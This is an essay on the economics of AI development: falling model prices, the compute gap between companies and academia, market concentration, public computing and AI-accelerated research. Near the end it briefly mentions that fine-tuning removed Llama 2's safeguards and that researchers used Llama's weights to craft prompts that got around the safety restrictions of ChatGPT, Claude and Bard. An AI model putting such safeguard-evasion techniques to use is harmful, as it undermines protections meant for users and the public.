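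In January 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents. This is one of the steeper declines. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given score falls 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it.

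*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier reported falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

None of these rates belongs in the catch-up sum, because the price of an answer depends on the company's profit margin, the size of the model, the number of tokens it generates and the chips that run it. A company can also lower the price by spending more on training, since a small model trained on extra text can replace a larger one that costs more to run.

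Developers increasingly do this. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weights models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. A model of a given size costs 20 times as much to train at that ratio as it would at the Chinchilla ratio, but no more to run. Training this way lowers what customers pay per answer but raises the cost of training a rival model.

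Even customers may not save as much as the 13-fold rate implies. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust for quality. The adjusted price per token roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026. Much of the difference is probably because Roodman tracked the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the wider market.

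Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models write so many more tokens that cheaper tokens no longer save the buyer money. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training text hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, equal to two thirds of the measured fall.

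### Frontier ability on a gaming card

People can also avoid paying per token by running an open-weights model at home. Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models overall. One such card, the RTX 5090, then cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. It can hold a model of up to 40 billion parameters, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, with room for the conversation and the supporting software.

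The best models of that size matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. The average lag was 7.4 months on that test and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The longer lag may be closer to what users notice, because developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests.

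Long reasoning leaves less of the card's memory for the model itself. Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens, but some reasoning models write 20,000 in one answer. Storing the intermediate results for that much text takes about 15 gigabytes instead of 7, which reduces the size of the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters.

The gaming-card comparison dates from August 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimates cover open-weights models of every size, which trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the 2026 gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open-weights models are much too large for a gaming card, so home users probably face a longer lag, but the steady gap gives no reason to think that lag has grown much.

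An individual can therefore afford to run a model at home but not to train it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B fits on the same card, but pretraining it would cost about $7 million, or 2,800 times the price of the card.

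## Publication counts and surveys: who still takes part

Companies now make almost all of the models that Epoch AI lists as notable because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies made 87 on their own, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities made one on their own, companies and universities together made five, and other organisations, such as non-profits, made two. In 2024, universities made none on their own, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026).

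A few companies account for much of the list. OpenAI released 19 of the 2025 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Since 2014, Google has made 191 notable models, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the leading universities, have made 26 each.

Academic laboratories made about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). By 2022, companies working alone made about 81%. The paper studied 650 notable models and defined large ones as those in the top quarter for training compute at the time.

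Companies also publish less of what an outsider would need to reproduce their models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models in 2025 and released it as open source for four. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 94 conference papers that introduced new models and found that about 81% of all-academic teams released their code, while the estimate for all-company teams was 32 percentage points lower.

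### How Epoch AI chooses notable models

Epoch AI's staff compile the list by hand from research papers, news, benchmark results and announcements from leading laboratories. They usually add a prominent model within days but may take months to add an obscure one, so recent counts could miss some small projects.

Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs to meet only one of several criteria to be listed. It can have more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical significance or the best result on a recognised benchmark. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million, is the most expensive, the threshold is about $4.9 million. A company can therefore get an undistinguished model listed by spending enough on training it, which no individual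 can do.

Epoch AI's older rules, the *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations and did not mention cost, which made it easier for cheap models to qualify. The change in criteria may have raised companies' share in recent years, but it can't explain the whole shift. Besiroglu and colleagues used an earlier version of the list, left out models that qualified only because many people used them, and still found a steep decline in academic work on large models.

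Cheap models can still be included. A model qualifies if it sets a record on a benchmark with at least 100 citations, and staff may also add one that offers the best performance for its cost on an important task.

The labels also hide some academic work. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) explains that Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry. A company model with a few university co-authors therefore counts as industry. People working alone have no separate category and would presumably come under "other", which had two models in 2025.

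### Studies of the compute divide

The debate about who can still do AI research took shape in 2020. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study how AlexNet's success in 2012 had changed who published. Because few researchers had expected graphics cards to become so important, Ahmed and Wahed could treat 2012 as a sudden change that affected AI much more than the rest of computer science.

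They used a method called synthetic control. It combines publication records from conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The difference between the actual number and this estimate is the effect of deep learning's rise.

Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than the estimate, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

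This is good evidence that the research became concentrated in fewer places, but weaker evidence that a lack of computing power was the reason. Ahmed and Wahed based that explanation on the words used in the papers, from which they found that large companies published more on deep learning than universities did. But deep learning also made experienced researchers and large private datasets more valuable, and large companies had more of both.

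In 2023, Ahmed and Wahed published broader measurements with Neil Thompson of MIT. The figures below come from a later Brookings article on the same research, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of the biggest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of 20 benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
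| Share of new AI PhDs whom industry hired | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Companies' share of benchmark records grew much faster than their share of conference papers. In 2020, 62% of papers at the leading conferences still had no industry co-author. Someone without a company's resources could still publish research, but was much less likely to hold a benchmark record.

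Besiroglu and colleagues also compared hardware across teams at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In 2021, teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The difference was greatest for the largest models. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

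They also examined about 1.2 million publications on 25 machine learning topics. When a topic's abstracts used 10% more words related to computing, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% for language modelling. The list of words includes "size" and "memory", which can appear in a paper that needed little computing, but the general pattern held when the team changed the list.

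### Whether more GPUs lead to more publications

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers with more computing do better at conferences. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks. The team found 5,889 papers about foundation models among the 34,828 that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They added about 600 papers that had been rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight conferences. Most of the papers in the study concern language models.

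Hao and colleagues measured computing in two ways, by the number of GPUs and by their combined maximum speed. Neither measure includes how long the GPUs ran, so a GPU used for a day counts the same as one used for a year.

The evidence linking GPU use to acceptance is weak. The paper's introduction links more GPUs to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but only ICLR publishes its rejected papers. The rejected ICLR papers used fewer GPUs on average and had fewer authors, yet the two groups largely overlapped. A few huge projects may explain much of the difference in averages, since accepted papers in the study used a mean of 46 GPUs but a median of four.

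Hardware is more clearly related to citations. Papers from institutions with more GPUs had slightly more citations, and the link was stronger for the GPUs' combined speed than for their number. The hardware may not have caused the difference, because institutions with fast machines also tend to have well-known researchers and more contacts. Some papers from institutions with modest hardware also had many citations.

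Missing data weakens all of these results. Only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs. To check the figures, which GPT-4o mini had extracted from the papers, the team surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Human readers found the number of GPUs in 172 of those papers, while the model found it in only 116. When both the paper and its author gave a number, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some had left experiments out of the published version.

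Still, most of this research appears to be affordable. In the survey, the median project lasted 123 days. Running four H100s continuously for that long would cost about $35,000 at the late-November 2026 price of $2.95 per GPU-hour, and few projects would need them all the time. An individual could pay for that, although the median project also had four people working on it. Papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than papers on adapting or using existing models.

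### What researchers say holds them back

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and published the results in a 2023 report, *The Main Resource Is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) analysed the same answers in more detail in *Resource Democratization*. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* confirms that both publications use the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence.

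The researchers found email addresses for about 31,000 people in the United States who had published in leading AI conferences or journals or worked in technical AI jobs. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities.

When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy computing.

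Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or people than because they lacked compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes changed one for that reason.

Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. Academics were more likely to say their compute needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the future. Academics who already used a lot of compute were the most worried group. Most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for a company.

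Respondents expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven the previous decade's progress, only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. The share who strongly agreed that better algorithms drove progress rose from 31% for the previous decade to 53% for the next. Kaplan later credited better algorithms with most of the progress in Anthropic's models, which partly supports the respondents' expectations.

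### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two studies seem to conflict largely because they asked different questions. Besiroglu and colleagues counted who builds large models, while CSET asked researchers what limits their projects. Both can be right if most researchers choose projects that suit their equipment. One respondent told CSET, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who has given up on training large models may truthfully report that finding good colleagues is harder than getting equipment.

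The survey also missed people who had left the field or had never managed to publish at a leading conference. If a lack of compute had kept them out, including them would have made compute look more important. The results cover fewer than 2% of the people CSET had addresses for, and those who answered may not be typical of the rest.

The CSET survey might also get different answers today, because CSET finished it a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many more researchers now work on foundation models, the kind of model that needs the most computing. At the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, these models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024.

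The hardware findings are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry teams had much more powerful machines, but CSET found no meaningful difference in GPU-hours. This may be partly because an hour on an old graphics card counts the same as an hour on a new data-centre chip. A few companies with enormous clusters can also raise the industry average without changing what most industry researchers use. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found little difference between typical academic and industry projects, but many more industry projects at the top of the range.

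The two sides disagree about what to do. Ahmed and Wahed concluded that governments might need to provide a national research cloud. Gelles and colleagues warned that free computing might mostly benefit people who already use a lot of it, and so widen the gap.

### Public computing

The main American attempt to give researchers more computing power is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The government began with a smaller pilot, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) notes that Congress has not given the programme permanent legal authority.

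These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Grok 4's final training run cost an estimated $490 million, 14 times the award for the new centre. Even the full proposal would have provided only about $433 million a year for the whole country.

Public computing on the scale of Grok 4 could greatly change what small teams can do in ordinary research, even if it produced no frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. If 900 teams shared that amount, each could run 31 H100s for a year, nearly eight times as many GPUs as the median paper in Hao and colleagues' study used.

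Past experience gives some support to Gelles and colleagues' warning. Between 2014 and 2023, the most research-intensive American universities had 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three quarters of the computing time. These universities also employ many of the researchers who do this sort of work, so the figures don't prove that the system was unfair. Another programme, ACCESS, approves small requests quickly and has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027. These figures don't show how many users, if any, had no institutional backing.

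Other governments have similar programmes:

- The European Union offers supercomputer time through a body called EuroHPC and is setting up "AI factories" to help researchers and companies use it. BLOOM had already shown that public machines could train a large model.
- The United Kingdom has its own AI Research Resource.
- Canada's national platform has seen academic demand for GPUs grow 25-fold since 2013. In the years before 2023, it could meet only 20% of that demand.
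- China's government-sponsored laboratories give researchers more money and computing than their counterparts elsewhere, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Chinese research organisations made a notable share of the large models that came from outside industry.

A supercomputer does not make a university competitive with the largest companies. The biggest model of its kind that Besiroglu and colleagues could find from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

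The kind of computing support researchers receive may also affect their work. Trišović and Sivaloganathan studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite foundation models. They used a language model to classify each paper by whether it modified a foundation model, used one unchanged or only mentioned one. Researchers who acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to modify models and to work with open weights. Those who acknowledged cloud credits from companies were more likely to work with closed models, but no more likely to modify or use foundation models overall.

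These are only correlations, since a team may ask for hardware because it already plans to modify an open model, or ask OpenAI for credits because it wants to use GPT-4. But credits for a closed model don't give access to its weights, so they are little help to someone who wants to learn to build a model.

### What researchers outside the companies study

Many researchers responded to the rising cost of training by studying models that companies had already trained. Google released BERT in 2018, and between 2019 and 2021 the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its close relatives more than tripled to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers. Some of this work tried to find out what BERT had learned and how it worked, a field researchers nicknamed "BERTology".

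By 2024, it was normal to work with models that had already been trained. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 13% of papers were mainly about pretraining, 36% about adapting trained models and 49% about using them. The last group includes work on making models cheaper to run, more reliable and safer. Academics wrote about three quarters of the papers. Even if they had written every paper on pretraining, at least four fifths of their papers would have been about something else.

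Evaluation and data are also common subjects. About 32% of the papers were mainly empirical studies of existing models, including tests of their abilities and biases. Another fifth consisted mostly of papers that introduced datasets or benchmarks. One person can do much of this research with open weights and a few GPUs.

The evidence for a move into interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is weaker. Hao and colleagues had a category for explainable AI, but together with security, data mining and several other fields it made up less than 8% of the papers. They assigned each paper to only one field, so they may have counted interpretability studies of language models as language research.

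The evidence for work on efficient training methods is better, but most of it comes from contests outside the conferences, such as the NanoGPT speedrun that produced the Muon optimizer.

All of this research depends on what companies choose to release. Among papers for which Trišović and Sivaloganathan could identify no funding, 83% had a main model with open weights. Researchers in poorer countries increasingly rely on models they can't download. Among Global South papers that used or modified models, the share that worked only with closed models, through a company's online service, rose from 0.4% to 10%. A company can change or withdraw such a model at any time, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

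People who work for neither a university nor a company hardly appear in these studies. Of roughly 6,500 papers in Hao and colleagues' sample, only 239 had a senior author in this group, and that number includes people at hospitals and other organisations. The actual number of independent researchers is probably higher, because many publish code, model weights or blog posts instead of conference papers.

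## Economic arguments about the concentration of AI capability

A model is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy. Some economists expect this to leave a few companies in control of the strongest models, even if none of them acts unfairly. Others expect cheaper rivals to catch up so quickly that no company can keep its lead or its profits.

### From fixed costs to a few companies

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, gave an early version of the first argument. A developer has to pay for chips, data and staff before it sells anything. After that, each extra customer adds only the cost of running the model:

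average cost = fixed cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving one unit

Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and $1 per million tokens to run. A company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens breaks even at $1.50 per million. A rival with a tenth of the sales has to charge $6. The larger company can charge less, attract more customers and spend the revenue on a better model. It can also sell the same model to hospitals, banks and travel agents, while a rival that serves one industry has to recover the whole development cost from that industry.

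Early leaders may also get chips, data and staff that latecomers can't. For example, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Secrecy also helps early leaders. After ChatGPT came out, Google began holding back AI papers until it had turned the research into products.

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They thought the market might still be large enough for a few leading companies. They expected intense competition in less capable models, because older chips and less specialised engineers are good enough to build them.

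*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, focuses more on companies that own several layers of the business. One company may own the data centres, the model, the office software people use to access it and the records of that use. A customer who has arranged files, security and staff training around that company's products will find it expensive to leave. Competing models may also run on the same company's servers, so customers with many models to choose from may still depend on a few owners of hardware.

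### How the steps hold up in 2026

AI developers face a high initial cost, but paying it once does not secure a lasting position. The Vox article *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) contrasts them with Facebook, whose users stayed because other people used it. An AI company has to keep paying for new and more expensive models.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that serving customers costs little. Copying the weights is nearly free, but running them takes chips, and models that reason at length generate many tokens. If serving a million tokens cost $10 in the example instead of $1, the two companies would break even at $10.50 and $15. The smaller one would need a price 1.4 times as high, rather than four times.

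There is much better evidence that revenue pays for the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year at the time of writing in 2026.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash, so it needs revenue to keep growing quickly.

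People who make this argument overstate how exclusive access to chips is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by speed. Including the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half. The other chips did different work, such as selecting what people see on social media. The estimate is rough, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how long new chips sit unused before they are switched on.

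Newcomers may be unable to get chips even if a large share is outside the leading laboratories. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI, which mostly rents, had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, while an individual with $100,000 can rent about four for a year.

The leading companies' share of AI computing is also growing. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

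Owning chips has not been enough to lead, however. Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, yet in late 2025 it was still trying to catch up, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was offering researchers enormous pay. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent one of its two large data centres in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Chips seem to go to companies with the customers to pay for them, which makes revenue a more important advantage than early control of hardware.

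### Whether competition removes the profits

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors, because small open models could be trained on the answers of large ones. Vipra and Korinek replied that such imitations lacked the breadth of the originals, citing the Berkeley experiments with ChatGPT's answers.

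The engineer's case grew stronger in June and July 2026, when three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, presented models that came close to the best American ones at much lower prices. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train. In the earlier example, a rival that spends $50 million on training instead of $500 million breaks even at $1.50 with only a tenth of the leader's sales, so its lower training cost exactly offsets the leader's advantage of size.

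Open weights add to the pressure on prices. A cloud company that runs someone else's model has no training cost to recover, so it can charge little more than the $1 it spends on computing. The original developer then has to match that price or offer something better.

Prices in 2026 show some of this pressure. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported in August that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and that Anthropic had dropped a plan to charge more for Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the most expensive model to run on the Artificial Analysis index that November. Vipra and Korinek predicted much the same pattern of competition behind an expensive frontier.

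Whether a few companies have too much power depends partly on what counts as the market. Someone who needs the best available model for a hard research problem has very few sellers to choose from, while someone who wants help with emails has dozens. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is a poor measure of market power, because efficient companies can win customers fairly.

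Customers may not need many AI developers to benefit from competition. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model of identical companies that each choose how much to sell. With *m* companies, their power to raise prices is 1/*m* of a monopolist's, so it falls to a third with three companies and a tenth with ten, but only to 4% with twenty-five. By this reasoning, four or five strong developers would give customers most of the benefit of competition, even if no individual could join them.

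Lower development costs do little to help an individual compete. Even a tenth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run is $49 million, 490 times the largest individual budget. If profits fall too far, progress will also slow, because someone has to pay for the experiments that lower-spending developers learn from. A leader will most likely earn a lot for a few months after each advance and much less once others match it.

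### Making models, using them and choosing what to study

A few companies can control who makes frontier models without controlling who uses them. Zhang (2026), in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, complains that using a model has become easy while making one has become almost impossible. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. DeepMind kept it closed at first and released an open version about a year later. The release let far more people use the program but didn't increase the number who could afford to develop the next one.

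Development of the strongest models is now very concentrated. Access is much less so, since anyone can pay for a frontier model or download one that is a few months behind. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that companies have stronger models they have not released, and guesses that they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. Two people with access to the same model can therefore get very different amounts of work from it, depending on how much computing they can use.

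Companies and outside researchers share control of the research agenda. Academics still write most papers about foundation models, and the Muon optimizer began in a public contest before large developers adopted it. Companies influence this work by deciding which weights and methods to publish. Marciniak worries that free cloud credits may also steer universities towards topics that suit the provider's products. As prices fall, a few companies could therefore lose their control over access but still strongly influence what outsiders can study.

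### Scrutiny and private power

Outsiders usually need a company's permission to check its claims about its strongest models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the most detailed checks so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

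Other researchers therefore cannot repeat METR's analysis, and readers have to trust its judgement. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing a laboratory's methods could speed up a race that many people want to slow. METR also had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. But the arrangement relies on the company's goodwill, and a university with its own large cluster would depend less on that goodwill. Marciniak similarly argues that academic freedom is worth little to scientists who cannot test the systems they want to question.

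Marciniak is also concerned about what he calls private governance, in which a company's terms of service can determine what research people may do with a model and when they lose their accounts. Vipra and Korinek add that a business built on one model could fail if the supplier withdrew it, and that an error in a widely used model could spread to every product based on it.

Marciniak does not consider concentration itself a violation of human rights. He argues that the risk is greatest when four conditions occur together: people need the service, they cannot easily replace the provider, they cannot see how it makes decisions, and nobody can effectively review those decisions. He also acknowledges that large companies can pay for innovation and make sophisticated tools widely available.

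Open weights make the second condition less likely for many users. A shop that loses access to one chatbot can switch to another, perhaps at some expense. Switching does not help a researcher who wants to know whether the leading model is safe, because studying a different model would not answer that question.

### The case for fewer developers

Some AI safety researchers prefer a small number of developers because governments can monitor them more easily. Vipra and Korinek describe the related concern that companies under heavy competition will release models too soon and spend too little on safety. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* finds that concentration can also make it easier to fund public benefits from AI profits, because the profits are larger, though this does not show that society is better off overall.

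The strongest worry about wide access concerns dangerous abilities. Scharre (2024) notes in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 took only 19 hours to train and was then posted online for anyone to download. An individual can easily afford that much training. The low cost of fine-tuning therefore lets one person remove a model's safeguards as well as build an excellent specialised model.

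Releasing one company's weights can affect other companies. In 2023, researchers used Llama's weights to design prompts that got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Supporters of open weights can reply that the weakness already existed and that the researchers gave the companies a chance to fix it. This reply is less convincing for dangers that can't be fixed quickly, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

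Concentration has safety risks of its own. Vipra and Korinek point out that a company with monopoly profits has more money to build powerful models quickly. It can also spend more on lobbying, and might persuade governments to adopt rules that keep smaller competitors out. They therefore recommend keeping the market open to new companies while regulating the leaders somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, quality and fair access.

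Restrictions may only delay the spread of AI capability. Scharre expected that developers cut off from better chips could still match frontier models after two or three years, as long as others published better methods. That delay could still be valuable if governments and companies used it to prepare defences. But in 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were only about four months behind the frontier despite American limits on chip exports. Those limits may have been looser than Scharre assumed, so the shorter gap doesn't fully test his forecast, but it makes the case for concentration weaker than it was in 2023. A government can supervise a few companies at home and still have little influence over strong models that anyone can download from abroad.

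### What AI research agents change for a person alone

Skilled labour used to be one of the main things an individual lacked. An AI agent can now do some of a specialist's work for a few dollars an hour. This helps a person working alone more than it helps a company, which already had specialists.

But companies use the same agents, and often better ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Anthropic regularly tests how much each model can speed up a piece of training code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed. By April 2026, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, made it about 52 times as fast. Each Anthropic engineer was also producing eight times as much code, although the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerates the gain.

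METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests had clear answers, so the estimate is less certain for messier work.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI must be increasing researchers' output. A model's ability depends on both its methods and its training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that increase, or four- to ninefold.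 Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, though people often judge their own productivity poorly.

Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, a person with the same agents and no extra chips would benefit much less than Anthropic did.

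The formula Tadepalli uses gives a rough idea of the difference. If agents multiply everyone's labour by ten, a person whose compute stays the same makes progress 3.5 times as fast. A company that also quadruples its R&D compute, the rate at which OpenAI's total compute grew in 2024 and 2025, makes progress 6.6 times as fast, so its lead grows.

The example favours the individual, because agents run on chips too. Someone with $10,000 has to divide it between paying for agents and paying for the experiments they suggest. A company can buy research labour almost as fast as it can get chips, without spending months hiring people. An individual's free time is therefore less of an advantage than it was when Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting AlexNet.

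In 2023, Vipra and Korinek wrote that if models learned to improve themselves, lasting advantages would go to established companies that invested even more. According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's S-1, the company now presents such self-improvement as central to its business and warns that it will lose to competitors without it. A company selling shares has reason to make its plans sound important, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

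If the frontier moves twice as fast and open-weight models still trail it by four months, their users would miss as much progress as eight months used to bring. They would still have much better models than before, and their agents could do more for them. Original ideas remain the best opportunity for someone working alone, because the agents in the optimiser contests mostly tuned and combined methods that people had already invented.
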